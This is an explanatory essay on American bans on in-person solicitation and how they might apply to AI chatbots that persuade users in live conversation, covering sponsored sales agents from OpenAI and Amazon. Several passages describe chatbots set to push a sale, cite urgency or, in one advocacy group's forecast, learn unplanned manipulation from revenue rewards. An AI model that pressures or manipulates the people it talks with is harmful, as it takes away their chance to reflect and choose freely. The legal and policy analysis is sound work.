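# In-person solicitation bans and AI that persuades in live conversation

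## Live solicitation, written advertising and AI that persuades

Live solicitation means seeking business in person, by telephone or by similar direct contact, and expecting a reply on the spot. American states may ban some of it, such as a lawyer visiting an injured stranger in hospital to offer legal services, but the Constitution generally protects the same offer in a letter or a newspaper advertisement. AI systems now make commercial offers in conversation. They resemble advertisements in some respects and visiting salespeople in others, and it is not obvious which rules suit them.

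### One offer, delivered three ways

Suppose a roofing company wants to sell a homeowner a $14,000 roof after a hailstorm. If it sends her a letter, she can leave it on the kitchen table for a week, call two other roofers and ask a sister who knows about building. The letter is written advertising, meaning any written offer that the reader can put aside and answer later or not at all.

The company can also send a salesperson to her door. The roof and the price are the same, but the salesperson points at the loose shingles, has an answer ready when she wants to think about it, and waits with a pen for her to sign. She can end the visit only by turning away someone standing in front of her. The visit is also uninvited contact, because the salesperson started it.

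Or she opens a chat window on her phone. The chatbot quotes $14,000. She types that this is too much, and it proposes monthly payments. She types that her husband should see the figures, and it offers to write him a summary or, under different instructions, mentions that the discount ends at midnight. The words reach her as text, as the letter did, and she can close the window without offending anyone. But the chatbot answers her particular objection within seconds, and it can continue for as long as she does. This is a persuading chatbot, meaning an AI system that talks with a person in real time, in text or voice, and that someone has set to win agreement, a purchase, a donation or a change of view.

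### The legal vocabulary

To solicit is to ask a particular person for business. All three versions of the roofer's offer are also commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a transaction. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than political speech. *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association (1978)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, traces this fairly recent protection through a 1976 decision that let pharmacists advertise drug prices and a 1977 decision that let lawyers run truthful newspaper advertisements. A chatbot that argues for a candidate in an election does not propose a transaction, so a legislature has much less room to restrict it than to restrict the roofer's chatbot.

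A preventive ban, which courts call a prophylactic rule, forbids conduct because it is likely to cause harm, without requiring proof of harm in each case. Speed limits work the same way, since a driver can be fined for speeding on an empty road. In *Ohralik*, the leading case on live solicitation, the U.S. Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer under such a rule and considered it immaterial that no injury to the two people he had approached had been proven. A preventive ban on solicitation spares the authorities the difficult task of establishing what happened in a private conversation. But it also forbids harmless approaches, so its defenders have to show that harm is likely in the circumstances it covers.

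Lawyers also distinguish between forbidding a message and forbidding a way of delivering it. A law that stopped roofers from stating their prices would forbid a message, whereas a law against doorstep selling would still let them send those prices in a letter. Ohio's rule made a similar distinction. It let a lawyer give unsolicited advice and barred him only from accepting paid work as a result.

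The distinction is harder to draw for a conversation than for a letter. A letter is written before it is sent, so a regulator can consider its text separately from how it was delivered. In the chat, the chatbot offered the midnight discount only because the homeowner mentioned her husband. A rule about how a chatbot may converse will therefore affect what it says, even if the rule forbids no subject. Rules about live salespeople have the same effect, and courts have accepted some of them, but opponents of any new restriction could use this overlap to argue against it.

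### How a persuading chatbot works

Such a system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. When the user sends a message, the service assembles a document for the model. It starts with instructions from whoever deploys the chatbot, which the user does not normally see, followed by any product information and stored facts about the user, and then the conversation so far. The model uses all of this to write its reply. The service adds each new message to the document, so the model can respond to "my husband should see the figures" without anyone having scripted an answer.

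How an AI agent sells depends largely on the deployer's instructions. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* offers companies an agent that answers customers from their own product and policy information, "using guidelines you control". One roofer could tell the agent to answer questions and stop, while another could tell the same model to return to the sale after every refusal. The platform can also set limits. OpenAI's rules require agents to disclose that they are AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics, according to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026). How well a ban on pressure tactics works depends on what counts as one and whether anyone checks the conversations.

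An AI's replies can also draw on information from outside the conversation, whereas a salesperson on a first visit knows only what they can tell from the street and the front garden. Amazon describes a shopping assistant that tailors its answers to each customer's activity on the site and uses information from the product catalogue, customer reviews and the wider web. A service with memory across sessions also saves facts from earlier conversations and gives them to the model in later ones. In an example from Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), the voice assistant Alexa+ draws on past conversations for a customer's favourite toppings and asks whether they would like a large pepperoni for a relaxing night in.

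Sources disagree about how much this knowledge helps a persuader. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), an advocacy group, argues that the information that makes an assistant useful also reveals how to influence the person it assists, including through insecurities they have disclosed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites a very large British experiment on political topics in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made them only slightly more persuasive. But that experiment tested personal details as an aid to political argument, while the advocacy group is worried about a seller having access to months of private conversation.

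The same model can communicate by text or by voice, with extra software to turn speech into text and back. The difference may be small for the user but large in law, since some rules depend on whether the contact was a telephone call, a written message or something else.

A seller that runs its own chatbot gains when the customer buys, a subscription service gains when the customer stays, and an advertising platform gains when businesses pay to appear in front of its users. One company may do all of these at once. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising beside consumer subscriptions, contracts with organisations and usage fees. The source of income affects what the deployer writes into the chatbot's instructions and what it measures afterwards, and it may also affect training. Developers improve models partly by rewarding outputs that achieve a chosen result,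 and the Center for Humane Technology expects a model rewarded for advertising revenue to learn methods of influence that no engineer designed. It made that forecast in November 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, and based it on reasoning about incentives, not on observations of a deployed system.

### Commercial use in 2026

The advertisements that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 were written advertising in a new location. They did not converse with users, although their selection already depended on conversation. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, OpenAI proposed labelled placements beneath the chatbot's answers for adults in the United States on the free and $8-a-month tiers. It excluded sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and promised that advertising would not influence the answers. In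 *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI explained that it matched advertisements to the topic under discussion, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with advertisements, but did not share the chats with advertisers. Osmundson reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) that, by October, a language model was interpreting what the user wanted over several turns, as part of a system that also ran an auction among advertisers.

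The January announcement had also described a future in which users could ask an advertisement questions before deciding to buy. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which make this possible. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes the company as saying that the user explains what matters to them, asks follow-up questions and takes a link to the business's website when ready. The exchange is labelled and kept separate from the user's original conversation.

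On 10 November OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* extended the idea to Business Agents, which eligible American online retailers and service firms can attach to their profiles. A user can open an agent when the business appears in an answer, and the business can also pay for advertisements that lead to it. Constantin reports that users must explicitly approve any purchase or sharing of personal data, and that purchases take place on the seller's own site for now. Going to that site gives the buyer a moment outside the conversation, but this step may not last, since OpenAI is developing payments by agents with the card company Visa.

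The potential audience is very large. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports more than 100,000 advertisers so far, 89 countries and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. These figures cover all ChatGPT advertising, most of which need not involve a sponsored conversation, and the agents are available only to some American businesses.

Amazon has gone further towards closing the sale inside the conversation. In March it announced the general release in the United States of advertising prompts that can open a conversation with its shopping assistant, then called Rufus and renamed Alexa for Shopping in May (*Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts*, 2026). More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Nearly a fifth of shoppers who interact with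 one of these prompts keep talking about the brand. Adding prompts to one type of brand advertisement raises conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) by 6 per cent.

In June Amazon launched Alexa+ Agentic Ads on its Echo Show devices, which combine a screen with a voice assistant. A customer sees an advertisement, asks about it aloud and completes the order without leaving the conversation. The first partners were the pizza chain Papa Johns and three musicians selling concert tickets. Charlotte Maines, a vice-president at the company, recommended the format to advertisers because it can "close the gap between intent and action". Few people would miss that gap when buying a pizza, but it gave the homeowner who received a letter about a roof a week to call two other firms.

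With most of these products, the user starts the conversation by clicking on an advertisement or asking it a question. An AI voice that telephoned the homeowner to sell her a roof would be uninvited contact in the ordinary sense, much closer to the salesperson at the door. The Echo Show falls somewhere between, because the advertisement appears unasked in the customer's home but the customer decides whether to speak to it.

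Chatbots could also be used for fundraising. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, cites a 2026 preprint in which chatbots could outdo experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. He adds that this was in an experimental setting, where researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot. A charity has to get people's attention first, which he considers the harder task.

### Persuasion, pressure and the power to restrict

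Arguments about these systems often conflate three questions that call for different evidence: whether an AI is persuasive, whether it applies pressure and whether the law may restrict it.

A chatbot is persuasive if people who talk with it change their minds, or buy, more often than similar people who do not. Several experiments have found large effects of this kind. But sound arguments can also be persuasive by this measure. Simon reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny.

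Pressure need not involve deception. Undue pressure is influence that wins agreement by reducing a person's chance to reflect, compare, consult others or leave, rather than by giving reasons. Even if the roofer's discount really does end at midnight, mentioning it just as the homeowner wants to consult her husband can rush her. A false claim in a letter deceives her but leaves her all the time she wants. Sales figures such as Amazon's 6 per cent cannot establish whether buyers were unduly pressured. Shoppers may have bought more because the prompts told them what they needed to know, or because the prompts hurried them past a comparison they would otherwise have made. Telling the two apart requires evidence about how the conversations went and whether the buyers were later content.

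Whether the law may restrict a chatbot depends partly on facts of this kind and partly on questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether the speech is commercial and how closely the restriction fits the harm. A state can sometimes impose a preventive ban without proving pressure in each case. But it may lack the power to restrict even a chatbot that has been proven persuasive, particularly one that argues about politics. And a restriction that a court would uphold may still be a bad idea if it keeps people from getting a quick, accurate answer about a product they want.

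Deciding whether to restrict a chatbot that persuades, or whether an existing restriction is sound, therefore involves several decisions. Their order matters because it is hard to choose or defend a limit before identifying the harm it should prevent.

1. Which harms justify the bans on live solicitation, and which of those harms depend on a human being's presence?
2. Do existing rules already treat a chatbot as live contact, and what do the laws on unfair persuasion and high-pressure selling add?
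3. Does conversation with an AI persuade people more than a static message, meaning a fixed text that does not respond to the reader?
4. What do chatbots do when they, or the companies behind them, have something to gain from the answer?
5. Taking the reasons for the bans one at a time, does each apply to a chatbot with more force than to a live solicitor, with less, or not at all?
6. How can a regulator measure undue pressure in a conversation? One candidate is the reversal rate, the share of people who withdraw a decision after time to reflect or after learning how the chatbot persuaded them.
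7. Which limit suits the pressure found: disclosure, a cooling-off period in which the buyer may cancel without giving a reason, a rule against uninvited contact, or a preventive ban?
8. Would that limit survive a challenge under the First Amendment?

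## Why courts treat live solicitation differently from written advertising

In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), two Phoenix lawyers won the right to publish newspaper advertisements listing their prices for routine work, including $175 for an uncontested divorce. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open what a state could do about a lawyer who made such an offer in a hospital room. *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978) answered part of that question less than a year later and remains the fullest account of why live solicitation is different.

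### Two injured teenagers

On 13 February 1974, an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard at his local post office that Carol McClintock, whom he knew slightly, had been in a car accident eleven days earlier. He telephoned her parents, visited them, and then went to the hospital, where the 18-year-old McClintock lay in traction. He offered to represent her and asked her to sign an agreement. She told him she would have to discuss it with her parents.

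Ohralik returned to the parents with a tape recorder under his raincoat. The driver who hit their daughter had no insurance, but he found that the family's own policy would pay up to $12,500 each to McClintock and her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert. The parents told him their daughter had phoned to say he could go ahead. Two days later he went back to her hospital room, and she signed a contract giving him a third of whatever she recovered.

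In the meantime he had gone, uninvited, to see Holbert on the day she came home from hospital. She was also 18 and had not finished high school. He told her he had a "little tip" for her, which was the insurance policy, and asked whether she would file a claim. She replied that she did not really understand what was going on. He offered to represent her for a third of the money, said she would owe him nothing if he failed, and told her to show her agreement by saying "O.K.," which she did.

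Holbert's mother told Ohralik by telephone the next day that they did not want to sue anyone or to have him as their lawyer. He insisted that her daughter had made a binding agreement. The insurance company was willing to pay Holbert but would not release the cheque while Ohralik claimed to represent her, and he demanded $2,466.66 before he would withdraw. McClintock also dismissed him, and he sued her for breach of contract. She settled by paying him $4,166.66 of her $12,500. The lawyer who concluded her claim charged $900.

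Both women complained to the county bar association. The state's disciplinary board recommended a public reprimand, but the Ohio Supreme Court suspended Ohralik from practice indefinitely. All eight US Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that Ohio could discipline him.

### The Court's seven reasons

Ohralik argued that he had only told people about their rights and about a lawyer who could help, as the Phoenix lawyers had in their advertisement. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that his solicitation and their advertisement served much the same function in this respect. Powell gave seven reasons for treating them differently, scattered through the opinion and its footnotes. Some of these reasons could apply to a different kind of persuader even if others do not.

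1. The solicitor wants an answer at once. A reader can act on an advertisement or not, whereas a person making an offer face to face often presses for a decision before the listener has had time to compare or reflect. Holbert agreed during a single visit. McClintock managed to put Ohralik off until she had consulted her parents, so the pressure does not always work.

2. The listener hears only one side. No relative or bar official is there to correct the solicitor or add what he has left out. The traditional First Amendment remedy for bad advice is better advice, but Powell saw little value in it when nobody has a chance to give any. Holbert's mother gave hers a day later, by which time Ohralik was calling the "O.K." a contract.

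3. The solicitor is a trained persuader. Federal regulators had already identified abuses in the face-to-face selling of ordinary goods. Powell considered the danger significantly greater with a lawyer, whom people may trust regardless of the lawyer's qualifications or their own need for one.

4. The listener is injured, distressed or inexperienced. Misfortune makes a person easier to influence. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote a separate opinion, pointed out that both women were in pain and may have been on medication.

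5. The approach is an uninvited intrusion that the listener cannot simply look away from. A reader who dislikes an advertisement can turn the page. Powell counted the distress of an unwanted visit as a harm in itself, even if the lawyer means well and nothing else goes wrong.

6. The solicitor has a financial interest in the answer. A lawyer who wants the fee may settle a good claim too quickly or pursue a hopeless one. Powell dealt with this in a footnote and conceded that it can happen in any legal representation, but he thought that a lawyer who goes looking for paid work may face a special conflict of interest.

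7. There is usually no witness and no public record. Anyone can read an advertisement, including the authorities. After a private conversation, the only two people who know what was said may disagree, and one of them may have been too upset at the time to remember the details.

Ohralik's recordings show that a tape does not necessarily solve the problem of proof. He secretly taped Holbert as well as the McClintocks, and maintained that the Holbert tape contained everything said at her house. She testified that it left out his opening remarks. According to her, he had introduced himself as a lawyer, said he was representing McClintock and offered to represent her too. He disputed her account, but admitted that he had not turned on the recorder until he was sitting in the living room. Powell suspected that Ohralik made the recording to preserve evidence of her consent. A recording protects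 the listener much less when the persuader makes it and chooses when to start than when it begins with the first word and someone else keeps it.

Several of the seven reasons would also apply to a client who walks into a lawyer's office. She too may know nothing about the law and be alone with a trained advocate who wants her business. Powell addressed this objection in footnote 24. A person who seeks out a lawyer has already chosen that lawyer, at least for a first consultation. She has also decided when to go and whether to bring someone, and has had a chance to talk to family, friends or a referral service. Holbert had made none of these choices when Ohralik arrived.

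The footnote therefore relies heavily on who starts the contact. But the choices it lists protect a client mainly by giving her time and access to other people before the conversation. Powell did not discuss the client who walks into an office on impulse, knowing nothing about the lawyer, and so starts the contact without getting much of that benefit.

Ohio's rule allowed a lawyer who gave unrequested advice to a close friend or relative to accept the work that followed. The same applied to a former client if the advice was on a related matter. Powell thought such approaches were unlikely to cause the same problems.

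### Why Ohio did not have to prove harm

Ohralik conceded that a state could punish fraud, intimidation and undue influence (in contract law, obtaining an agreement by unfair persuasion or abuse of trust). But Ohio had not found him guilty of any of these. It had punished him for soliciting two clients and obtaining their agreement. He argued that the First Amendment required proof of a specific injury.

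The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the rule was a preventive ban. In defence of the ban, Powell argued that a state could reasonably presume that, in circumstances like these, solicitation by a lawyer would injure the listener "more often than not", and that a state would rarely succeed if it had to prove what happened in a private conversation. Both arguments were easier to accept because commercial speech receives less protection.

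The first part is a prediction about frequency, and Powell offered no figures for it. He relied on the circumstances and on regulators' experience with doorstep selling. The second part depends entirely on the conversation being private. If the authorities could reliably find out what had been said, they could punish only the abusive solicitors, and a ban on all solicitors would need another justification.

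It was also unclear how wide a ban the decision allowed. Powell's conclusion covered only soliciting "under circumstances likely to pose dangers that the State has a right to prevent". Marshall joined this part of the ruling because he considered it narrow. In his view, the wrong lay in Ohralik's methods and the condition of the people he approached. Ten years later the Court cited the case for the broader rule that a state may ban all in-person solicitation for profit by lawyers. That rule also covers a lawyer who makes a polite offer to a healthy and experienced adult, although several of the seven reasons barely apply to such an offer.

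### From the hospital room to the letterbox

The justices ruled for the lawyer in *In re Primus*, decided the same day. Edna Smith Primus had spoken in South Carolina to a group of women who had been sterilised as a condition of receiving public medical assistance. She later wrote to one of them, Mary Etta Williams, that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a non-profit that brings civil-rights cases, would like to sue the doctor on her behalf. The help was free. South Carolina publicly reprimanded Primus, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the reprimand.

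Primus was pursuing political aims, and neither she nor the ACLU's lawyers would have taken a share of any damages. The Court held that where political expression is at stake, a state must show that misconduct actually took place, not just that solicitation could lead to abuse. A preventive ban that is lawful against a lawyer seeking fees may therefore be unlawful against one recruiting for a cause.

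Primus had also made her offer in a letter, which the Court thought had given Williams the chance to decide deliberately. After the letter arrived, Williams went to see the doctor about her sick child. The doctor's lawyer was there and asked her to sign a release giving up her claim. She signed it and telephoned Primus from the doctor's office to say that she would not sue. The letter had left her free to refuse the ACLU, but she made her final decision after the other side's lawyer asked her in person, which is much closer to the situation that worried Powell in *Ohralik*.

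Primus differed from Ohralik in her motive as well as her method, so her case could not settle whether a letter sent for profit deserved similar protection. The next two cases settled that question. In 1982 an Ohio lawyer named Zauderer advertised in 36 newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, he received more than 200 inquiries and sued on behalf of 106 women. Two of the women who responded testified that they would not otherwise have learned they had a claim. Ohio reprimanded him, relying partly on *Ohralik*.

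In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish a lawyer for offering truthful legal advice in an advertisement and accepting the clients it brought. The Court reasoned that a printed advertisement usually lacks the persuasive force of a trained advocate's presence and is unlikely to press readers for an immediate yes or no. Ohio also argued that it needed a preventive rule because statements about the law are hard to verify, but the Court rejected this argument because a restriction on truthful commercial speech must be closely fitted to its purpose.

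Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented from this part of the decision. She complained that the U.S. Supreme Court's majority saw less danger "simply because the solicitation does not occur in person". She had a point about the evidence, because the majority inferred the effect of a lawyer's presence from common experience and cited no comparison between people who had received the same offer by different means.

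In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a letter that Shapero, a Kentucky lawyer, wanted to send to homeowners facing foreclosure. Unlike a newspaper advertisement, it was addressed to particular people in trouble. His draft warned that they might be about to lose their homes, offered free information and urged them to "Call NOW, don't wait." The state's advertising commission did not find the letter false or misleading, but Kentucky prohibited letters aimed at people the lawyer knew needed legal help. Its courts reasoned that such people might feel overwhelmed and be easy to influence.

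The justices replied that a homeowner facing foreclosure is just as overwhelmed when she reads a newspaper advertisement, which the state could not forbid. The test was whether the lawyer's way of reaching her let him exploit her condition, and they wrote that in this respect "the mode of communication makes all the difference". She could put a letter in a drawer and return to it later, or throw it away. The letter also didn't add to any invasion of her privacy, because that had already occurred when the lawyer found out about the foreclosure.

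*Shapero* shows that training (reason 3), distress (reason 4) and financial interest (reason 6) make live pressure more dangerous but are not enough by themselves to justify a ban. Shapero was as well trained as Ohralik and had the same interest in being paid, and his readers were in serious trouble, yet Kentucky lost. The Court instead explained *Ohralik* by the potential for abuse in a face-to-face encounter, where the listener is pressed for an immediate answer, and by the difficulty of regulating something that nobody else can see.

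The Court suggested several ways a state could check a lawyer's letter. The state could require the lawyer to file each letter with an agency, to prove that a foreclosure was really under way or to explain how he had learned of it. It could also require a label identifying the letter as an advertisement. These measures would mean more work for the regulator, but the majority thought the free flow of truthful commercial information was worth the extra work.

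The majority did recognise a danger that a letter written for a particular person may lead her to overestimate how well the lawyer knows her case, or to think her problem is worse than it is. O'Connor, dissenting again, took this more seriously. She argued that a personalised letter suggests its sender knows and cares about the recipient, and that people who find the courts intimidating will have trouble ignoring one from a lawyer. Other lawyers would also rarely see such letters, so the sender would have less reason to worry about professional reputation. On her account, a letter can have some of the force of a personal approach. She still agreed that in-person solicitation was inherently more open to abuse than almost any written message.

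### A thirty-day wait for letters

Seven years later, O'Connor wrote for the majority when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a restriction on letters by five votes to four in *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995). Florida prohibited lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives to offer their services in a personal-injury or wrongful-death case until 30 days after the accident. The Court distinguished this rule from Kentucky's because it was meant to protect privacy as well as prevent undue influence, it lasted only a month, and Florida had produced evidence of harm. In an earlier case, the Court had struck down Florida's ban on in-person solicitation by accountants because the state had no such evidence.

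The Florida Bar had studied lawyers' advertising for two years. Lawyers in the state were sending 700,000 solicitation letters a year, 40 per cent of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey, 54 per cent of the general population said that contacting people about an accident violated their privacy. In a sample of people who had received lawyers' advertising by post, 45 per cent thought it was meant to take advantage of gullible or unstable people, and 27 per cent said it had lowered their opinion of lawyers and the courts. The Bar also submitted angry complaints, including one about a letter that reached a family on the day of a funeral.

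This evidence supports the claim that the letters offended people and hurt lawyers' reputation, but it does not show that they led anyone to choose a bad lawyer or accept a bad fee. The sample also covered people who had received lawyers' advertising in general, many of whom may not have been in an accident. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, criticised the evidence more harshly. He objected that the Bar's 106-page summary included none of the surveys themselves and little about how they had been conducted, and he could find only two pages that summarised a study of Floridians' attitudes to letters from lawyers.

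The majority's theory of harm also differed from the one in *Shapero*, where the reader could avoid the problem by throwing the letter away. O'Connor reasoned that in Florida, receiving a letter within days of a death was already an injury, and throwing it away would not undo that. This extends reason 5, the uninvited intrusion, from visits to letters. But the majority accepted only a short delay, and stressed that injured people could still find lawyers through television, billboards, telephone directories and letters sent to the general population.

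### Asking for money in airports and outside post offices

Courts have drawn the same distinction in cases that don't involve lawyers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kokinda* (1990), two volunteers for a political group set up a table on the pavement outside a post office in Bowie, Maryland, and asked for contributions, sold books and handed out literature. Postal employees received 40 to 50 complaints in several hours. The record includes the content of only one, from a customer who knew that the Girl Scouts were not allowed to sell cookies there. The volunteers refused to leave, and a magistrate convicted them of soliciting on postal premises.

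The Court upheld the convictions. O'Connor, writing for four justices, reasoned that someone who asks for money is more intrusive and intimidating than someone who gives out information, and holds up other people on the pavement. Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, emphasised how little the rule prohibited. The volunteers could speak about politics and even hand out leaflets with requests for donations, as long as they did not ask in person for money on the spot.

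Two years later the International Society for Krishna Consciousness challenged similar restrictions at the three main New York airports. Its members approached travellers as part of a religious ritual that included raising funds. In *International Society for Krishna Consciousness v. Lee* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban on repeatedly asking for money inside the terminals. In the companion case, *Lee v. International Soc. for Krishna Consciousness, Inc* (1992), it struck down the ban on handing out literature in the same terminals.

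The majority reasoned that a person asked for money has to listen, decide and search for a wallet, often in a crowd. It added that a dishonest solicitor can target travellers who cannot easily get away, such as those with children or a physical impairment, and that people with a plane to catch seldom stop to complain. Kennedy again focused on immediate payment. A fundraiser who handed out addressed envelopes would not break the rule, because the traveller could decide later whether to post a cheque. Chief Justice William Rehnquist disagreed about the leaflets, which he thought burdened tired and hurried travellers in much the same way.

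These cases show that the concern about live requests extends to unpaid volunteers and religious believers. But they do not give the government a general power to forbid such requests. In both, the government was managing its own property, and most of the justices who upheld the rules asked only whether they were reasonable for a post office or an airport. The postal rule applied only on postal premises, and the airport authority still allowed fundraising on the pavements outside the terminals.

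### What the ban costs

Marshall agreed that Ohio could discipline Ohralik, but he doubted that a state should ban all solicitation by lawyers. He pointed out that the prohibition began as etiquette. In a small community, a good lawyer's reputation was supposed to bring in clients by word of mouth, and seeking them out was considered beneath the profession's dignity. In a city, that arrangement favoured people whose acquaintances knew about lawyers. It also favoured large firms with corporate clients over lawyers who worked alone. Marshall added that some historians believed established lawyers had developed the rules partly to keep recent immigrants out of the profession.

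His other objection was that bans deprive people of information. Many fail to pursue a claim because they do not know they have one or cannot find a competent lawyer. Even Ohralik had told the two women, usefully and apparently correctly, that they could collect from the McClintocks' insurance although the other driver had none. McClintock eventually received the full $12,500.

Powell accepted that the ban had probably begun as etiquette, but replied, convincingly, that a rule can still be justified if it now serves a better purpose. He added that Ohio had not banned unrequested advice and that the advertisements protected in *Bates* would provide another source of information. This second argument is weaker in practice, since a lawyer who cannot accept the case has little reason to drive to a hospital and explain an insurance policy to a stranger.

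The ban also leaves other persuaders free to approach the same people. Powell acknowledged in a footnote that insurance adjusters often visit accident victims who don't yet have a lawyer and ask them to sign away their claims. He said these visits raised many of the same dangers but were mostly outside the bar's control, although courts examine such agreements critically. Kennedy made a similar objection to Florida's 30-day rule for letters. He argued that evidence disappears quickly after an accident, and that the other side's investigators could contact the victim at once while a lawyer who wanted to help had to wait. He added that Florida already let clients cancel some contracts with lawyers within a stated time, which would protect anyone who regretted signing without keeping the offer from them.

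Marshall wanted states to consider narrower rules. The Justice Department had suggested allowing all solicitation except the false, misleading, undignified or champertous kind (champerty is paying for someone else's lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds). The District of Columbia Bar had considered proposals to replace its prohibition with a ban on false statements and on approaching people who had made it known that they did not want to hear from the lawyer. Such a rule would protect anyone who knew to object in advance, but it would have done little for Holbert, who did not know that Ohralik was coming.

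Powell could point out that even some advocates of reform wanted to keep the ban where the danger of exploitation was clear, so the two justices were not far apart on a case like Ohralik's. They disagreed about ordinary, honest approaches to people capable of making a decision. Powell's "more often than not" is a claim about frequency, and the natural way to test it is to look at places that let lawyers solicit in person. A useful study would compare how often clients recruited there and clients who found their own lawyer later complain, try to cancel, or pay more than they would have elsewhere.

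## Deciding whether a chatbot counts as live contact under existing rules

A conversation with a chatbot resembles both the hospital visit in *Ohralik* and the letter in *Shapero*, and the people who write solicitation rules have not agreed on how to classify it. The classification often depends more on words in the rule such as "live", "person" or "interactive" than on how much pressure the chatbot applies.

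Suppose a woman hurts her back in a car crash, and a law firm she has never dealt with wants to represent her for a fee. She might open a chat window on the firm's website and ask an AI system about her claim. An AI voice might phone her the day after the crash. Or the firm's chatbot might text her about the crash and answer her replies.

Most rules that address these cases apply only to lawyers, so they do not cover the roofer's chatbot. But bar authorities have spent more than twenty years trying to define live electronic contact, and a legislature that wanted to restrict other sellers could borrow their wording, though that wording has faults.

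### From "real-time electronic" to "person-to-person"

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct. The rules apply only in states that adopt them, and states often change the wording. In 2002 the ABA extended Model Rule 7.3's ban on soliciting in person and by live telephone to include "real-time electronic contact".

According to a commentary published by the American Bankruptcy Institute, neither the rule nor its comments defined the phrase, although the ABA's explanation showed that the ABA was thinking of internet chat rooms. Utah added its own definition, which required immediate and interactive responses "between individuals". In 2010, the Philadelphia Bar Association read the phrase much more narrowly. It advised that the ban applied only where the recipient would find it socially awkward or difficult not to answer at once,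 and reasoned that everyone knew they could ignore an email or a chat room comment. According to the commentary, this opinion was well reasoned but risky to rely on, because it bound no court and seemed to contradict the rule's plain meaning.

Philadelphia's test would give odd results for chatbots, because messages that are lawful from a chatbot that identifies itself could become unlawful if the chatbot passed as human. Few people feel rude closing a window on a computer program, but they might if they thought a person was waiting for an answer.

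The ABA removed the phrase in August 2018. Gleason (2018), in *Recent amendments to Rules 7.1 — 7.5 of the ABA Model Rules*, explained the change to Connecticut's chief justice on behalf of the ABA committee that was asking states to adopt it. He wrote that real-time electronic communication had come to include texts and tweets, which he considered closer to writing because the reader can pause before answering and feels less pressure to answer at all. A chatbot replies immediately, while people who text usually leave gaps, but the reader can still take as long as she likes to answer.

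Under the current model rule, a solicitation is a communication that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, initiates and directs to a specific person, offering legal services in a particular matter for which the lawyer knows, or has reason to know, the person needs them. The ABA's comments exclude websites, other messages to the general public and replies to requests for information. When a significant motive for a solicitation is the lawyer's financial gain, the rule forbids it only by "live person-to-person contact". Lawyers may still approach other lawyers, family, close friends, people they have worked with before and businesses that routinely buy the same type of legal service.

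When a woman opens the chat window, the rule does not treat the conversation as a solicitation, however hard the chatbot presses her, because she began it. The rule's ban on coercion, duress and harassment does not apply either, since it covers only solicitations. Other rules still require the firm to be truthful with her.

### Whether an AI voice is a person

Minnesota's *Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients*, last amended in September 2022, follows the ABA's text. A comment defines live person-to-person contact as meeting someone face to face, speaking to them live by telephone or using "other real-time visual or auditory person-to-person communications". It excludes chat rooms, text messages and other writing that recipients may easily disregard. The firm's chatbot may therefore text the injured woman and keep the conversation going, unless she asks it to stop or it coerces or harasses her.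 The same would apply to a lawyer who typed the messages personally.

An AI telephone call is harder to classify. It is auditory and happens in real time, so the answer depends on whether it is also "person-to-person".

On one reading, the phrase requires a human at each end. The comment describes the danger as the "private importuning of the trained advocate" and mentions the lawyer's presence. Neither fits a synthetic voice very well. Oddly, though, under this reading the firm could not hire a human caller to telephone the woman, because lawyers generally answer for people who break the rules on their instructions, but it could have an AI voice say the same words.

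The other reading is that "person" refers to the parties. On this reading, a call made on a firm's behalf comes from the firm, even if a chatbot does the talking. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) gives this some support, since New York adopted the ABA's wording in June and its rules define a person to include corporations, partnerships and any other entity. But the comment also requires a "direct personal encounter", which would be an unnatural way to describe a meeting with a partnership.

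The second reading fits the history better. The ABA was separating speech from writing in 2018, and Gleason's letter does not suggest that anyone wanted to let machines make calls that people could not. Two of the comments' main concerns also apply to an AI call, since the listener has no time to reflect and the parties may later disagree about what the caller said. But a disciplinary board might hesitate to punish a lawyer who had relied on the ordinary meaning of "person". A state that wants to cover AI calls should amend its rule instead of waiting for a test case.

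### States with wider wording

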